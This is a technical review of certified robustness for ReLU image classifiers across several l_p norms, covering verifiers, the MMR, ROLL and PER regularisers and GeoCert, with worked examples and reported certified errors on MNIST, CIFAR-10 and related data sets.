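# Geometric regularisation for certified robustness in several l_p norms, and why its guarantees stay small

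## What it means to certify a classifier in several norms

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one of a fixed list of classes. Most image classifiers are neural networks, and after ordinary training, a change to the picture too small for a person to notice can change the class they return. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered picture is called an adversarial example. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certified networks, traces the systematic study of this weakness to Biggio and colleagues, who treated it as a security problem, and to Szegedy and colleagues, who found it independently in deep image classifiers.

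*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) noted that attackers had broken many of the defences in papers at one recent conference before its review period ended. A certificate is a mathematical proof that a classifier's decision on one picture stays the same under every perturbation in a given set, so no attack within that set can change it. The set usually contains all perturbations up to some size, as measured by a particular norm, and a proof for one norm may not carry over to another. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced a training method called MMR-Universal and reported the first networks with non-trivial certificates in three common norms at once.

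### Three measures of size

A picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It is a point in a space of d = 784 dimensions, and a perturbation δ is a list of 784 pixel changes. For p ≥ 1 the l_p norm of δ is

‖δ‖_p = (|δ_1|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p).

The l_1 norm adds up the absolute changes. The l_2 norm is Euclidean length. The l_infinity norm, the limit as p grows, is the largest change to any pixel. An l_p ball of radius ε is the set of all perturbations whose l_p norm is at most ε. For MNIST, Croce and Hein used radii of 1 in l_1, 0.3 in l_2 and 0.1 in l_infinity. Each perturbation in the table below lies in exactly one of those three balls.

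| Change to the picture | l_1 norm | l_2 norm | l_infinity norm | Ball that contains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel changes by 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | l_1 |
| One pixel changes by 0.15 and 100 others by 0.025 | 2.65 | 0.29 | 0.15 | l_2 |
| All 784 pixels change by 0.1 | 78.4 | 2.8 | 0.1 | l_infinity |

The first change is a single bright or dark dot, and the last is a faint pattern over the whole picture. (Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so a white pixel can only get darker and a black one only lighter.) A classifier that withstands one of these changes may still fail on the other.

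### When no ball contains another

Certifying several norms is only a harder task than certifying one if no ball swallows the others. For p smaller than q, every vector in d dimensions satisfies

‖δ‖_q ≤ ‖δ‖_p ≤ d^(1/p − 1/q) · ‖δ‖_q.

The left inequality is an equality for a vector with one non-zero entry, and the right one for a vector whose entries all have the same size. Both extremes matter for the radii. If ε_p is at most ε_q, the l_p ball fits inside the l_q ball. If ε_p is at least d^(1/p − 1/q) · ε_q, the l_q ball fits inside the l_p ball. Neither contains the other exactly when

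ε_q < ε_p < d^(1/p − 1/q) · ε_q.

For p = 1 and q = infinity the exponent is 1, since 1/infinity counts as 0. With d = 784, ε_1 = 1 and ε_infinity = 0.1, the condition becomes 0.1 < 1 < 78.4, which holds. The l_2 radius of 0.3 also satisfies the condition, with 0.3 < 1 < 8.4 for the l_1 ball and 0.1 < 0.3 < 2.8 for the l_infinity ball.

In high dimensions, most of the volume of this l_1 ball lies inside the l_infinity ball, so geometry alone does not show that attackers would use the parts of the balls that stick out. To test this, Croce and Hein attacked ordinarily trained networks on four image collections with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that repeatedly moves the picture in a direction that raises the network's loss and then pulls it back into the allowed ball. None of the successful l_1 perturbations lay in the l_infinity ball, or vice versa. The l_2 ball was less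 distinct, since on MNIST all the successful l_2 perturbations also lay in the l_infinity ball.

### Attack error and certified error

Under the union threat model the attacker may use any perturbation that lies in at least one of the balls. The robust test error is the share of test pictures that the classifier gets wrong when the attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for each. Computing it exactly is NP-hard in general, so researchers bracket it:

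attack error ≤ robust test error ≤ certified error.

The attack error is the share of test pictures that the classifier gets wrong without an attack or that some attack breaks. It is a lower bound on the true error, because every broken picture comes with an adversarial example, but a failed attack doesn't prove that none exists. The certified error is the share of pictures that the classifier gets wrong or that nobody has proven safe. This is an upper bound, since each proof rules out every attack in the set, while a missing proof may simply reflect a weak method of proof. Both figures count wrongly classified pictures because, as Brau and colleagues point out, a certificate shows only that a decision is stable, not that it is correct. Certified accuracy is 100% minus the certified error.

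The union raises both bounds, because an attacker needs to succeed in only one of the three balls, and a picture stays uncertified if the proof is missing for any one of them.

One MNIST network shows how attack error and certified error bracket the exact robust error in a single norm. Wong and Kolter trained it for l_infinity perturbations up to 0.1, measured an attack error of 4.11% with PGD and proved a certified error of 5.82%. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, later determined whether each test image had an adversarial example and found a robust test error of exactly 4.38%. PGD had missed some adversarial examples, and it missed many more at larger radii. On a network of the same design trained for a radius of 0.4, PGD found an error of 39.22%, but the exact value was 48.98%.

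### The distance from a point to a hyperplane

Proofs are easy for a classifier that is affine, meaning a linear function plus a constant. Two classes then meet along a hyperplane, the set of points z with w·z + b = 0 for some weight vector w and number b, and the decision cannot change before the perturbation reaches it. The l_p distance from a picture x to that hyperplane is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

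The l_q norm in the denominator is the dual norm of l_p. The dual of l_1 is l_infinity, the dual of l_infinity is l_1, and l_2 is its own dual. If x + δ lies on the hyperplane, then w·δ = −(w·x + b). By Hölder's inequality, |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q · ‖δ‖_p, so ‖δ‖_p is at least |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q. Some δ always attains equality. For l_1 it puts the whole change on the pixel with the largest weight, for l_infinity it changes all pixels by the same amount in directions set by the signs of their weights, and for l_2 it moves along w. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) gives the same argument, though its printed proof has ‖w‖_p in two places where the lemma correctly has ‖w‖_q.

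Whether an input is safely far from a hyperplane can depend on the norm. Suppose that w has one entry of 1 and 783 entries of 0.1, and that w·x + b = 2. The dual norms of w are then 1, about 2.97 and 79.3, so the distance from x to the hyperplane is 2 in l_1, about 0.67 in l_2 and about 0.025 in l_infinity. At the MNIST radii, the image is safe in l_1 and l_2, but an l_infinity attacker can cross the boundary with about a quarter of the allowed change. With more than two classes, the distance is computed from the difference between the predicted class's weights and those of each rival, and the smallest distance is the exact radius within which the decision holds.

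### Linear regions and stable units

A neural network is not affine, but a ReLU network is affine in pieces. Its hidden units each compute an affine function of the previous layer's outputs and pass the result t through the ReLU function, max(0, t). A unit is active if t is positive and inactive otherwise. With one hidden layer the network computes

f(x) = W_2 · max(0, W_1·x + b_1) + b_2.

Now hold fixed which units are active, and let S be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. The maximum disappears, and

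f(x) = (W_2·S·W_1)·x + (W_2·S·b_1 + b_2),

which is an affine function. It holds for every input that produces the same pattern of active units. Those inputs form a linear region, a polytope with flat faces, and the faces lie on hyperplanes where the input of some hidden unit is zero. In deeper networks the same reasoning goes through layer by layer. As Croce and colleagues spell out, a network with N hidden units has each of its linear regions as an intersection of N half-spaces, and one forward pass through the network yields the affine function and all N hyperplanes around a given picture.

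A stable unit is a ReLU whose input keeps the same sign over the whole perturbation set. If every unit is stable over a ball, the ball lies inside one linear region, the network is affine on it, and the hyperplane formula determines exactly whether the predicted class can change within the ball. MMR, the training penalty from which MMR-Universal was developed, is designed to make units stable by pushing the hyperplanes away from the training images. Each unstable unit switches between active and inactive somewhere in the ball, so k of them can produce up to 2^k activation patterns. In practice, most units are stable in networks trained for robustness. Wong and Kolter's MNIST network has 4,804 ReLUs, and for l_infinity perturbations of up to 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues could prove that all but about 121 were stable per image on average.

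### Two verifiers

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a classifier's decision stays constant on a given ball. The certified errors for MMR-Universal come from two verifiers.

The convex relaxation of Wong and Kolter replaces the network with a relaxed one whose reachable outputs form a convex set containing all the outputs of the real network over the ball. If the predicted class beats every rival on this larger set, it does so for every perturbation in the ball. To build the relaxed network, the method computes, layer by layer, a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the input of each ReLU over the ball. It leaves stable units unchanged and replaces the graph of each unstable ReLU with the filled triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). For l_infinity, finding the worst case is a linear program with as many variables as the network has activations. Wong and Kolter avoid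 solving it by using the dual problem, where any feasible solution gives a valid lower bound on the margin between the predicted class and a rival. One backward pass through a slightly modified network produces such a solution. The norm enters the bound only through the term −ε‖v‖_1, where v is the vector that the backward pass produces at the input. For an l_p ball the term becomes −ε‖v‖_q, because by Hölder's inequality ε‖v‖_q is the most that a perturbation of l_p norm ε can change a linear function with weights v. The method therefore works for every l_p norm. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) restates it for an arbitrary norm ball and extends it to networks with skip connections. The bound is exact and agrees with the hyperplane formula when there are no unstable units, but each unstable unit can loosen it.

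The verifier of Tjeng and colleagues represents each ReLU exactly by writing the network as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For an unstable unit with input x, output y and input bounds l and u, a binary variable a records whether the unit is active, and four inequalities, y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a and y ≤ x − l·(1 − a), force y to equal max(0, x). If a could take any value between 0 and 1, the same inequalities would describe Wong and Kolter's triangle, so the exact method amounts to the relaxation plus a search over the on-off choices. Stable units need no binary variable, so the verifier first tightens l and u, using fast interval arithmetic and then linear programs only where the sign of x is still in doubt. A solver then searches the ball for a point at which a rival class wins. It either finds an adversarial example, proves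 that none exists, or runs out of time, in which case the image counts as uncertified. Tjeng and colleagues give formulations for l_1, l_2 and l_infinity. Croce and Hein used the exact verifier only for l_infinity, because the preliminary steps that make the search practical work well only there, and relied on the relaxation for l_1 and l_2. Their l_infinity certificates are therefore tighter, which matters when comparing certified errors across norms.

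### Low attack error with a certified error of 100%

Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network after adversarial training, in which the network learns from pictures that an attack has altered. Several attacks in all three norms combined brought its error to only 4.7%, but its certified error for the union was 100%, because the verifiers could not prove any of the 1,000 test pictures safe in all three balls. Croce and colleagues had earlier remarked that upper bounds for adversarially trained networks are often vacuous. Adversarial training changes the network's behaviour on the perturbations that the attack finds, but it includes nothing to make units stable. When many units are unstable, the slack of the relaxation builds up from layer to layer until the relaxed set includes outputs in which another class scores highest, although no real perturbation produces them. The exact verifier has no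 slack, but it cannot search so many on-off choices within its time limit.

So a certified error of 100% depends on the verifier as well as the network. On ordinary MNIST networks with only two or three hidden layers of 20 units, Tjeng and colleagues found that the largest l_infinity radius that relaxation-type methods could certify was less than half the true one. They also took a robustly trained network with one hidden layer and set the smallest 80% of its first-layer weights and the smallest 25% of its second-layer weights to zero. The test error went from 4.18% to 4.22%, and the share of pictures with a known adversarial example rose from 14.36% to 15.03%. The certified error still fell from 30.81% to 18.26%, because the network had become easier to verify, though no safer. Adversarially trained networks can also get good certificates. The same verifier reached a certified error of 7.21%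 in l_infinity on an adversarially trained MNIST network with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights, although it had up to 20 minutes of solving time per picture, where Croce and Hein allowed two.

A classifier can be certified in one norm but not in another. Croce and Hein also tested an MNIST network trained with Wong and Kolter's method for l_infinity. In that norm, its certified error and its error under attack were both 4.4%. In l_2, the attacks raised the error to only 2.8%, yet the certified error was 100%. The network may well be robust in l_2, but nobody had a proof, and the training had done nothing to make one possible.

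## 2018 to 2019: enlarging the linear region around each training point

Croce and colleagues trained networks to keep their units stable around an input, which neither ordinary nor adversarial training aims to do. They used the linear region around an input to derive a radius within which the decision cannot change, and turned the two distances that determine this radius into a training penalty, the Maximum Margin Regularizer (MMR). Their work appeared online in 2018 and at AISTATS, a machine learning conference, in 2019. The formulas hold for every l_p norm, but they trained each network for only one norm.

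### Two distances from one forward pass

Suppose that a network has L hidden layers, with weights W^(l) and offsets b^(l) in layer l, and a final layer L + 1 that returns one score per class. Running it on an input x shows which units are active, and a diagonal matrix S^(l) records them for layer l, just as S did for the network with one hidden layer. As long as this activation pattern holds, the input to every unit is an affine function of the picture. In the first layer that function has weights V^(1) = W^(1) and offsets a^(1) = b^(1). In every later layer

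V^(l) = W^(l)·S^(l−1)·V^(l−1) and a^(l) = W^(l)·S^(l−1)·a^(l−1) + b^(l).

Now number all the hidden units from 1 to N, and write v_j and a_j for the weights and offset of unit j. At any point z in the linear region of x, unit j receives the input v_j·z + a_j, and its hyperplane is where this is zero. The formula for the distance from a point to a hyperplane then gives the boundary distance of x:

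d_B(x) = min over j of |v_j·x + a_j| / ‖v_j‖_q.

The final layer works the same way. If u_s is the row of V^(L+1) that belongs to class s, f_s is the score of that class and c is the predicted class, the decision distance is

d_D(x) = min over s ≠ c of (f_c(x) − f_s(x)) / ‖u_c − u_s‖_q.

The quantity d_B is the distance from x to the edge of its linear region, even though some of the N hyperplanes may not touch the region and the formula for a unit in a deep layer holds only while the earlier units keep their states. At every point closer to x than d_B, all N affine functions have the same sign as at x. The first-layer units therefore keep their states, which makes the second-layer formulas valid, so the second-layer units keep theirs, and so on up the network. At distance d_B, some point lies on one of the hyperplanes, and the input of a unit reaches zero there.

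### The guarantee and its proof

The two distances together give a guarantee for every input:

- If d_D ≤ d_B, then d_D is exactly the l_p norm of the smallest perturbation that changes the decision.
- If d_D > d_B, then d_B is a lower bound on that norm.

The proof uses the fact that the network equals a single affine classifier on the ball of radius d_B around x. That classifier's decision cannot change until the perturbation reaches a decision hyperplane.

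Suppose first that d_D ≤ d_B. A perturbation shorter than d_D stays inside the ball and reaches no decision hyperplane, so it leaves the decision unchanged. The closest point on the nearest decision hyperplane is at distance d_D, so it is also in the ball. The real network gives a rival class the same score as the predicted class at that point. Since a tie counts as a change, d_D is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the decision.

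If instead d_D > d_B, the ball of radius d_B contains no point of any decision hyperplane, so the decision is constant on it. Outside the ball, some units may have switched, so the affine function may no longer describe the network, and the true distance to the decision boundary can be smaller or larger than d_D.

In both cases the decision is safe up to the smaller of d_B and d_D.

### A network with two hidden units

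Suppose a two-class network has an input with two coordinates, x = (1, 1), and two hidden units, h_1 = ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1) and h_2 = ReLU(2x_1 − x_2 + 1). The predicted class leads the other by the margin h_1 + 0.5·h_2 − 1.2. Both units are active at (1, 1), so the margin is (x_1 + x_2 − 1) + 0.5·(2x_1 − x_2 + 1) − 1.2, or 2x_1 + 0.5x_2 − 1.7. Each distance is the value at (1, 1) divided by the dual norm of the weights, which is the largest absolute weight for l_1 and the sum of the absolute weights for l_infinity.

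| Affine function near (1, 1) | Value at (1, 1) | l_1 distance | l_infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unit: x_1 + x_2 − 1 | 1 | 1/1 = 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| Second unit: 2x_1 − x_2 + 1 | 2 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 |
| Margin: 2x_1 + 0.5x_2 − 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.8/2 = 0.4 | 0.8/2.5 = 0.32 |

The boundary distance is 1 in l_1 and 0.5 in l_infinity. The decision distances, 0.4 and 0.32, are smaller, so each is exactly the size of the smallest successful perturbation. In l_1, that perturbation lowers x_1 by 0.4. At (0.6, 1), the units return 0.6 and 1.2, and the margin is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.2 = 0. In l_infinity, the perturbation lowers both coordinates by 0.32, and the margin at (0.68, 0.68) is also zero.

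The l_infinity result is no longer exact if the constant in the margin changes from 1.2 to 0.2, which raises the margin at (1, 1) to 1.8. The linear region stays the same, but the decision distances grow to 0.9 in l_1 and 0.72 in l_infinity. The l_1 result is still exact because 0.9 is less than 1, the distance to the region's boundary. In l_infinity that boundary is 0.5 away, so the guarantee is only that no perturbation up to 0.5 succeeds. The true distance is about 0.87, at the point (0.13, 0.87), so the guarantee covers a little over half of it.

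### The MMR penalty

In ordinarily trained networks the linear regions are so small that d_B gives no useful guarantee. MMR enlarges them around the training points and moves the decision hyperplanes away at the same time. For a training point x with true class y it uses a signed decision distance,

d_D±(x) = min over s ≠ y of (f_y(x) − f_s(x)) / ‖u_y − u_s‖_q,

which is negative when the network gets x wrong. The penalty is

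MMR(x) = max(0, 1 − d_B(x)/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D±(x)/γ_D).

γ_B and γ_D are the target distances for training. Each term falls to zero once its distance reaches the target, and the second term is always greater than 1 for a misclassified point. In the first version of the two-unit example, with both targets at 0.8 in l_infinity and a correct prediction, the terms are 1 − 0.5/0.8 = 0.375 and 1 − 0.32/0.8 = 0.6.

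When the signed distance exceeds d_B, it may not equal the true distance to the decision boundary. Croce and colleagues still treat it as a good proxy because its denominator estimates how fast the difference between two class scores can change near x.

The regulariser needs a boundary term, even though an attacker doesn't care where a hidden unit switches, because the decision hyperplane describes the network only inside the linear region. If the region is tiny, even a large d_D guarantees robustness only within a tiny radius. The boundary term also helps other verifiers, because a unit whose hyperplane lies outside the ball is stable.

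For the same reason it isn't enough to move only the closest hyperplane. In practice Croce and colleagues averaged the penalty over the k_B nearest region hyperplanes and the k_D nearest decision hyperplanes:

kMMR(x) = (1/k_B)·Σ max(0, 1 − d_B^i(x)/γ_B) + (1/k_D)·Σ max(0, 1 − d_D±^i(x)/γ_D),

where the sums run over the i-th nearest hyperplanes, with i going up to k_B and k_D. This also speeds up training, since each update moves more hyperplanes. They lowered k_B steadily from 10% of the hidden units to 2%, which for a network with 1,024 units means from about 102 to about 20. The full training loss is the usual cross-entropy loss, which rewards a high score for the true class, plus λ times kMMR. A search over λ, γ_B and γ_D found that the best targets were usually equal, at 1.5 to 2 times the radius for which the network was to be certified.

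### Certified errors in one norm

The main experiments compared MMR with ordinary training, adversarial training and Wong and Kolter's method, which minimises a loss computed from their relaxation. The data sets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), German Traffic Signs (GTS) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). Croce and colleagues used a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, and a convolutional network with two convolutional layers of 16 and 32 filters and a dense layer of 100 units. They also trained networks with MMR and adversarial training together, using adversarial examples for half of every batch.

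For l_infinity, they used the first 1,000 test images and counted an image as certified if either the relaxation or the exact verifier proved it safe. For l_2, they used only the relaxation, on the full test set. The table gives the certified error of the convolutional networks, followed by their ordinary test error, both in percent.

| Data set, norm and radius | Adversarial training | Wong–Kolter training | MMR | MMR with adversarial training |
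|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l_infinity, 0.1 | 100 / 0.82 | 4.4 / 1.26 | 6.0 / 1.65 | 3.6 / 1.19 |
| Fashion-MNIST, l_infinity, 0.1 | 73.0 / 11.54 | 32.4 / 21.73 | 33.6 / 14.52 | 30.7 / 14.50 |
| GTS, l_infinity, 4/255 | 81.0 / 6.84 | 36.6 / 15.56 | 49.6 / 13.31 | 38.4 / 14.88 |
| CIFAR-10, l_infinity, 2/255 | 88.5 / 27.04 | 48.0 / 38.91 | 61.0 / 34.61 | 54.2 / 35.38 |
| MNIST, l_2, 0.3 | 100 / 0.87 | 6.0 / 1.11 | 11.6 / 2.57 | 9.7 / 2.12 |
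| Fashion-MNIST, l_2, 0.3 | 100 / 8.10 | 21.7 / 13.08 | 35.3 / 12.85 | 39.1 / 13.42 |
| GTS, l_2, 0.2 | 98.6 / 8.75 | 34.7 / 14.33 | 36.9 / 14.22 | 33.2 / 15.35 |
| CIFAR-10, l_2, 0.1 | 100 / 25.82 | 49.0 / 40.24 | 57.1 / 40.92 | 53.3 / 37.75 |

MMR had a much lower certified error than adversarial training in all 14 combinations of data set, network and norm, including those with fully connected networks. In 12 of the 14, the certified error of MMR with adversarial training was also below the attack error of the ordinary network. Certified error is an upper bound on the error under the worst possible attack, and attack error is a lower bound, so a stronger attack could not reverse this result. The margin was very small for the convolutional networks on GTS in l_2, at 33.2% against 33.3%.

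MMR did less well against Wong and Kolter's training. MMR alone had a higher certified error in all 14 combinations, and MMR with adversarial training had a lower one in only three. Croce and colleagues judged the combined method better overall in l_infinity, which makes sense only if ordinary accuracy counts too. Its test error was lower in all seven l_infinity combinations, and about seven points lower for the convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST. For l_2, they pointed out that the comparison favours Wong and Kolter, whose training directly optimises the bound used as the verifier.

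Stable units also made the exact verifier practical. On a convolutional MNIST network with ordinary training, it spent almost 2,000 minutes on 1,000 pictures and left nearly all of them undecided. With MMR it needed between 35 and 79 minutes, depending on λ, and settled at least 99.3% of them. Xiao and colleagues had published a different penalty that targets the stability of ReLU units directly, and for the same MNIST architecture they reported a certified error of 5.7% at a radius of 0.1, against 3.6% for MMR with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 the two were level, at 54.1% and 54.2%. (Their figures cover the full test sets, so small differences mean little.)

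### Training without the boundary term

To test whether the boundary term matters, Croce and colleagues trained networks that penalised only the decision distance. They then compared the average l_2 radius that Wong and Kolter's method could certify, and the average l_2 norm of the smallest class-changing perturbations that the Carlini–Wagner attack could find.

On MNIST, with one hidden layer, the average certified radius was 0.69 with the full penalty and 0.35 without the boundary term. The attack needed an average norm of 1.69 against both networks. The gap in certified radius was wider in a network that spread its 1,024 units over ten hidden layers. With the full penalty, the radius was 0.64 on GTS and 0.68 on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 0.12 and 0.13 without the boundary term. This is consistent with how the slack of a relaxation builds up from layer to layer when units are unstable.

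The certified radius was larger with the boundary term in all six comparisons, but the attack results were better in some and worse in others. So the term mainly makes robustness provable, and there is no consistent evidence that it increases robustness. It may also reduce accuracy somewhat. The network without it had lower test error in five of the six comparisons, by up to about 1.4 points, so the robustness comparisons are not between equally accurate networks.

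### How often the guarantee is exact

An input gets an exact answer when its decision distance is no larger than its boundary distance. Croce and colleagues counted such inputs for l_2, and the share varied widely between data sets. With MMR and one hidden layer, it was 99.97% on GTS, 11.22% on Fashion-MNIST and 0.20% on MNIST. (They also report 12,596 out of 12,630 pictures, or 99.73%, for what appears to be the same GTS network.) With ten hidden layers, the shares were 94.86%, 9.90% and 0.06%. On the convolutional networks, they ranged from 0 to 0.09%. Ordinary training never gave more than 1.12%.

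A high share of exact answers means that the decision boundary is closer than the edge of the linear region, not that the network is more robust. Choosing a smaller target for the distance to the decision boundary than for the distance to the region's edge can raise the share. The single-layer networks on GTS and MNIST had the same average certified radius of 0.69, although one had exact answers for nearly every picture and the other for almost none.

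Exact minimum perturbations are useful for checking attacks. Croce and colleagues compared them with the perturbations that the Carlini–Wagner attack found for the 12,596 traffic-sign pictures. The attack's perturbation was at least 10% too long for 2,330 pictures, at least 20% too long for 1,145, and 235% too long in the worst case. The attack came within 10% of the minimum on most pictures, but a robustness estimate based on it would have been far too high for many others.

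When the answer isn't exact, the region-based bound is often weak. For the MNIST network with one hidden layer, it certified an average l_2 radius of 0.22, where Wong and Kolter's method certified 0.69 on the same network. The 0.22 figure already includes the constraint that pixel values stay between 0 and 1, which raised the bounds by 20% on average. Because the region-based bounds are weak, the certified errors in the table come from other verifiers, and the region-based distances served more as a training target than as a proof. Croce and colleagues raised the MNIST bound from 0.22 to 0.29 by crossing into neighbouring regions. They flipped the unit whose hyperplane was nearest, recomputed the affine functions on the other side, and repeated this for at most five regions.

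### GeoCert: searching outward through the regions

Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, removed the limit on the number of regions. Their algorithm, GeoCert, moves from region to region until it reaches the decision boundary, then returns the exact distance to it for any l_p norm with p ≥ 1. GeoCert is used for verification, not training.

GeoCert keeps a list of facets, the flat faces of the regions it has explored, sorted by their distance from the input. At each step it takes the nearest facet off the list. If the facet is part of the decision boundary, the search ends. Otherwise GeoCert moves into the region on the other side and adds its facets to the list. The distance to the nearest remaining facet is a valid lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary at every step, because the ball of that radius around the input lies entirely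 inside regions where the decision has not changed.

The second version of the two-unit network, with the constant 0.2, shows how this works in l_infinity. The region around (1, 1) has facets at distance 0.5 for the first unit, 0.67 for the second unit and 0.87 for the decision boundary. GeoCert crosses the facet at 0.5 and finds no facet on the other side closer than 0.87, so the certified radius rises to 0.67. It then crosses the facet at 0.67, where the nearest piece of the decision boundary is at 0.93. The nearest facet left on the list, at 0.87, belongs to the decision boundary, so 0.87 is the exact distance. MMR's method would have stopped at 0.5.

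The search depends on Jordan and colleagues' proof that the linear regions of a ReLU network form a polyhedral complex, so any two regions that touch share a complete face of both. Each facet therefore borders at most two regions, and the outer boundary of a group of regions has no more pieces than the regions have facets in total. For an arbitrary union of polytopes, the number of boundary pieces can grow exponentially with the dimension.

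GeoCert can also skip regions by using an upper bound on how fast the margin between two classes can change. Given this bound, a facet where the margin is still large must be far from the decision boundary, so the search can postpone it. With this addition, GeoCert starts from the lower bound of Fast-Lip, a quick approximate verifier, and improves on it.

The networks in the experiments were tiny, with between 40 and 70 hidden units, and only had to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7. GeoCert and the mixed-integer program are both exact, so they agreed on the average distance over 128 pictures, and this distance was larger than the one Fast-Lip gave. For the network with 70 units, the exact methods gave 0.191 in l_infinity and 1.555 in l_2, compared with 0.136 and 1.289 from Fast-Lip. GeoCert was slower than the mixed-integer program in every test. In l_2, it took about 22 seconds per picture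 on the network with 40 units, while the mixed-integer program took about 6.

GeoCert gives a usable lower bound before it finishes. Jordan and colleagues compared it with a mixed-integer program on a network with 60 hidden units, with a limit of five minutes per picture. Neither exact method could finish, but GeoCert had the larger lower bound in every case they considered. In one case it reached 2.251 and the mixed-integer program reached 2.0. However, they ran the mixed-integer program only at radii of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, so part of the difference comes from the coarse steps.

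### The same distance, for stable gradients

Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) independently arrived at the boundary distance in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, for a different purpose. People often explain a network's prediction by its gradient, which shows how much each pixel affects the score. These explanations are unreliable if the gradient changes with every small change to the picture. The gradient is constant within a linear region, so the explanation provably stays the same for any change smaller than the boundary distance.

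For l_2 they used the same formula as Croce and colleagues. For l_1 they found the largest radius by bisection, checking at each step whether the region contained the ball's 2d corners. This check is enough because a convex region that contains all the corners contains the whole ball. They left out l_infinity because its ball has 2^d corners, but acknowledged in a footnote on the concurrent work that the dual-norm formula gives that distance directly.

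Their training penalty also differs. Write z_j for the input to unit j and ∇z_j for its gradient, which is the weight vector v_j. The boundary distance in l_2 is then the smallest ratio |z_j| / ‖∇z_j‖_2. Lee and colleagues found this ratio hard to optimise and replaced it with a smoother sum, averaged over the units:

‖∇z_j‖_2² + C·max(0, 1 − |z_j|).

The first part makes the gradient small, and the second keeps the unit's input away from zero. The constant C sets the balance between them. The method is called ROLL, for robust local linearity.

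On an MNIST network with four hidden layers of 300 units, ROLL raised the median l_2 boundary distance from 0.0006 to 0.0092 at the same 98% accuracy, and to 0.0297 at 97%. Even 0.0297 is only a tenth of the l_2 radius at which Croce and colleagues certified MNIST networks. On a recurrent network with 512 hidden units, trained to identify speakers, ROLL made the distances about four times as large at the same accuracy.

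A large boundary distance does not guarantee that the predicted class stays the same within that distance, so the decision distance also has to be checked. In the 97% network, some linear regions had grown large enough to hold several test pictures, and one region could contain both 1s and 7s. The gradient was the same for all of these pictures, but a decision hyperplane separated the 1s from the 7s.

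Lee and colleagues also trained an 18-layer residual network on 299 × 299 colour photographs, a much larger scale than the other geometric methods attempted. Computing the distances at this scale would have taken too much computation, so they estimated the gradient's stability from sampled perturbations instead. The result for this network therefore has no certificate.

### A fixed ball in place of the region

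Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk (2019), in *Training Provably Robust Models by Polyhedral Envelope Regularization*, still penalised distances to hyperplanes but stopped using the linear regions. They argued that region-based bounds are trivial in practice because the regions stay very small even in robust networks. This is too harsh for fully connected networks in l_2, where the average radii are 0.22 or more, but more plausible for convolutional networks, where almost no answers are exact.

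Their method begins with a ball of chosen radius ε and a relaxation of the network over that ball. The relaxation yields, for each rival class i, an affine function U_i·x' + p_i that is never larger than the true margin at any point x' of the ball. Where all these functions are positive, the predicted class wins. The hyperplanes on which they are zero form what Liu and colleagues call a polyhedral envelope of the decision boundary. If d is the distance from x to the nearest of them, and all the functions are positive at x, then the decision is safe up to the smaller of ε and d, where

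d = min over i of (U_i·x + p_i) / ‖U_i‖_q.

This has the same form as the guarantee behind MMR. The radius ε replaces the boundary distance as the limit within which the affine functions are valid, and d replaces the decision distance. However, the affine functions are now only lower bounds, so d may be small because the relaxation is loose rather than because the decision boundary is close.

For an image that is safe over the whole ball, the envelope gives the same result as Wong and Kolter's method. When their method fails at radius ε, it gives no guarantee for that image, but the envelope still certifies the smaller radius d if d is positive. On CIFAR-10, this gave a partial guarantee to between 10% and 20% of the test images that had none before.

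The training penalty, polyhedral envelope regularisation (PER), has the same form as the second term of MMR. It sums max(0, 1 − d_i/α) over the few nearest hyperplanes, where d_i is the signed distance to the hyperplane of class i and α is the target distance. PER needs no boundary term because the relaxation already accounts for units that switch inside the ball. It also works for networks with smooth activation functions, which have no linear regions for MMR to enlarge.

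Liu and colleagues used the same two architectures as Croce and colleagues and downloaded the trained MMR networks for comparison. In l_infinity, using the exact verifier, the convolutional MNIST network had a certified error of 1.47% at a radius of 0.1 when trained with PER and adversarial training, compared with 3.60% for MMR with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the certified error was 47.87% compared with 54.20%, and the test error was 26.66% compared with 35.36%. The two methods were probably not measured on the same test set, because the MMR figures match those for the first 1,000 test images, while 1.47% cannot come from 1,000 images. The CIFAR-10 gap is probably too wide to be explained by a difference in test sets.

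On a somewhat larger MNIST network, with three convolutional and two dense layers, PER did slightly better than CROWN-IBP, a training method based largely on interval bounds, at radii of 0.1 and 0.2. It did worse at 0.3 and 0.4, where the better of its two variants had a certified error of 20.12%, compared with 18.58% for CROWN-IBP. Liu and colleagues trained separate networks for l_infinity and l_2, as Croce and colleagues had done, so none of these certified errors applies to an attacker who can choose between the norms.

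## 2019: the convex hull of an l_1 ball and an l_infinity ball

The guarantee of Croce and colleagues covers one norm at a time. To find how far an input is safe in l_1.5, l_2 or l_3, one has to compute d_B and d_D again for each norm, and a training penalty that covered every norm directly would need infinitely many terms. Croce and Hein showed in a paper posted online in 2019, and presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2020, that the distances in l_1 and l_infinity are enough to guarantee robustness in every l_p norm.

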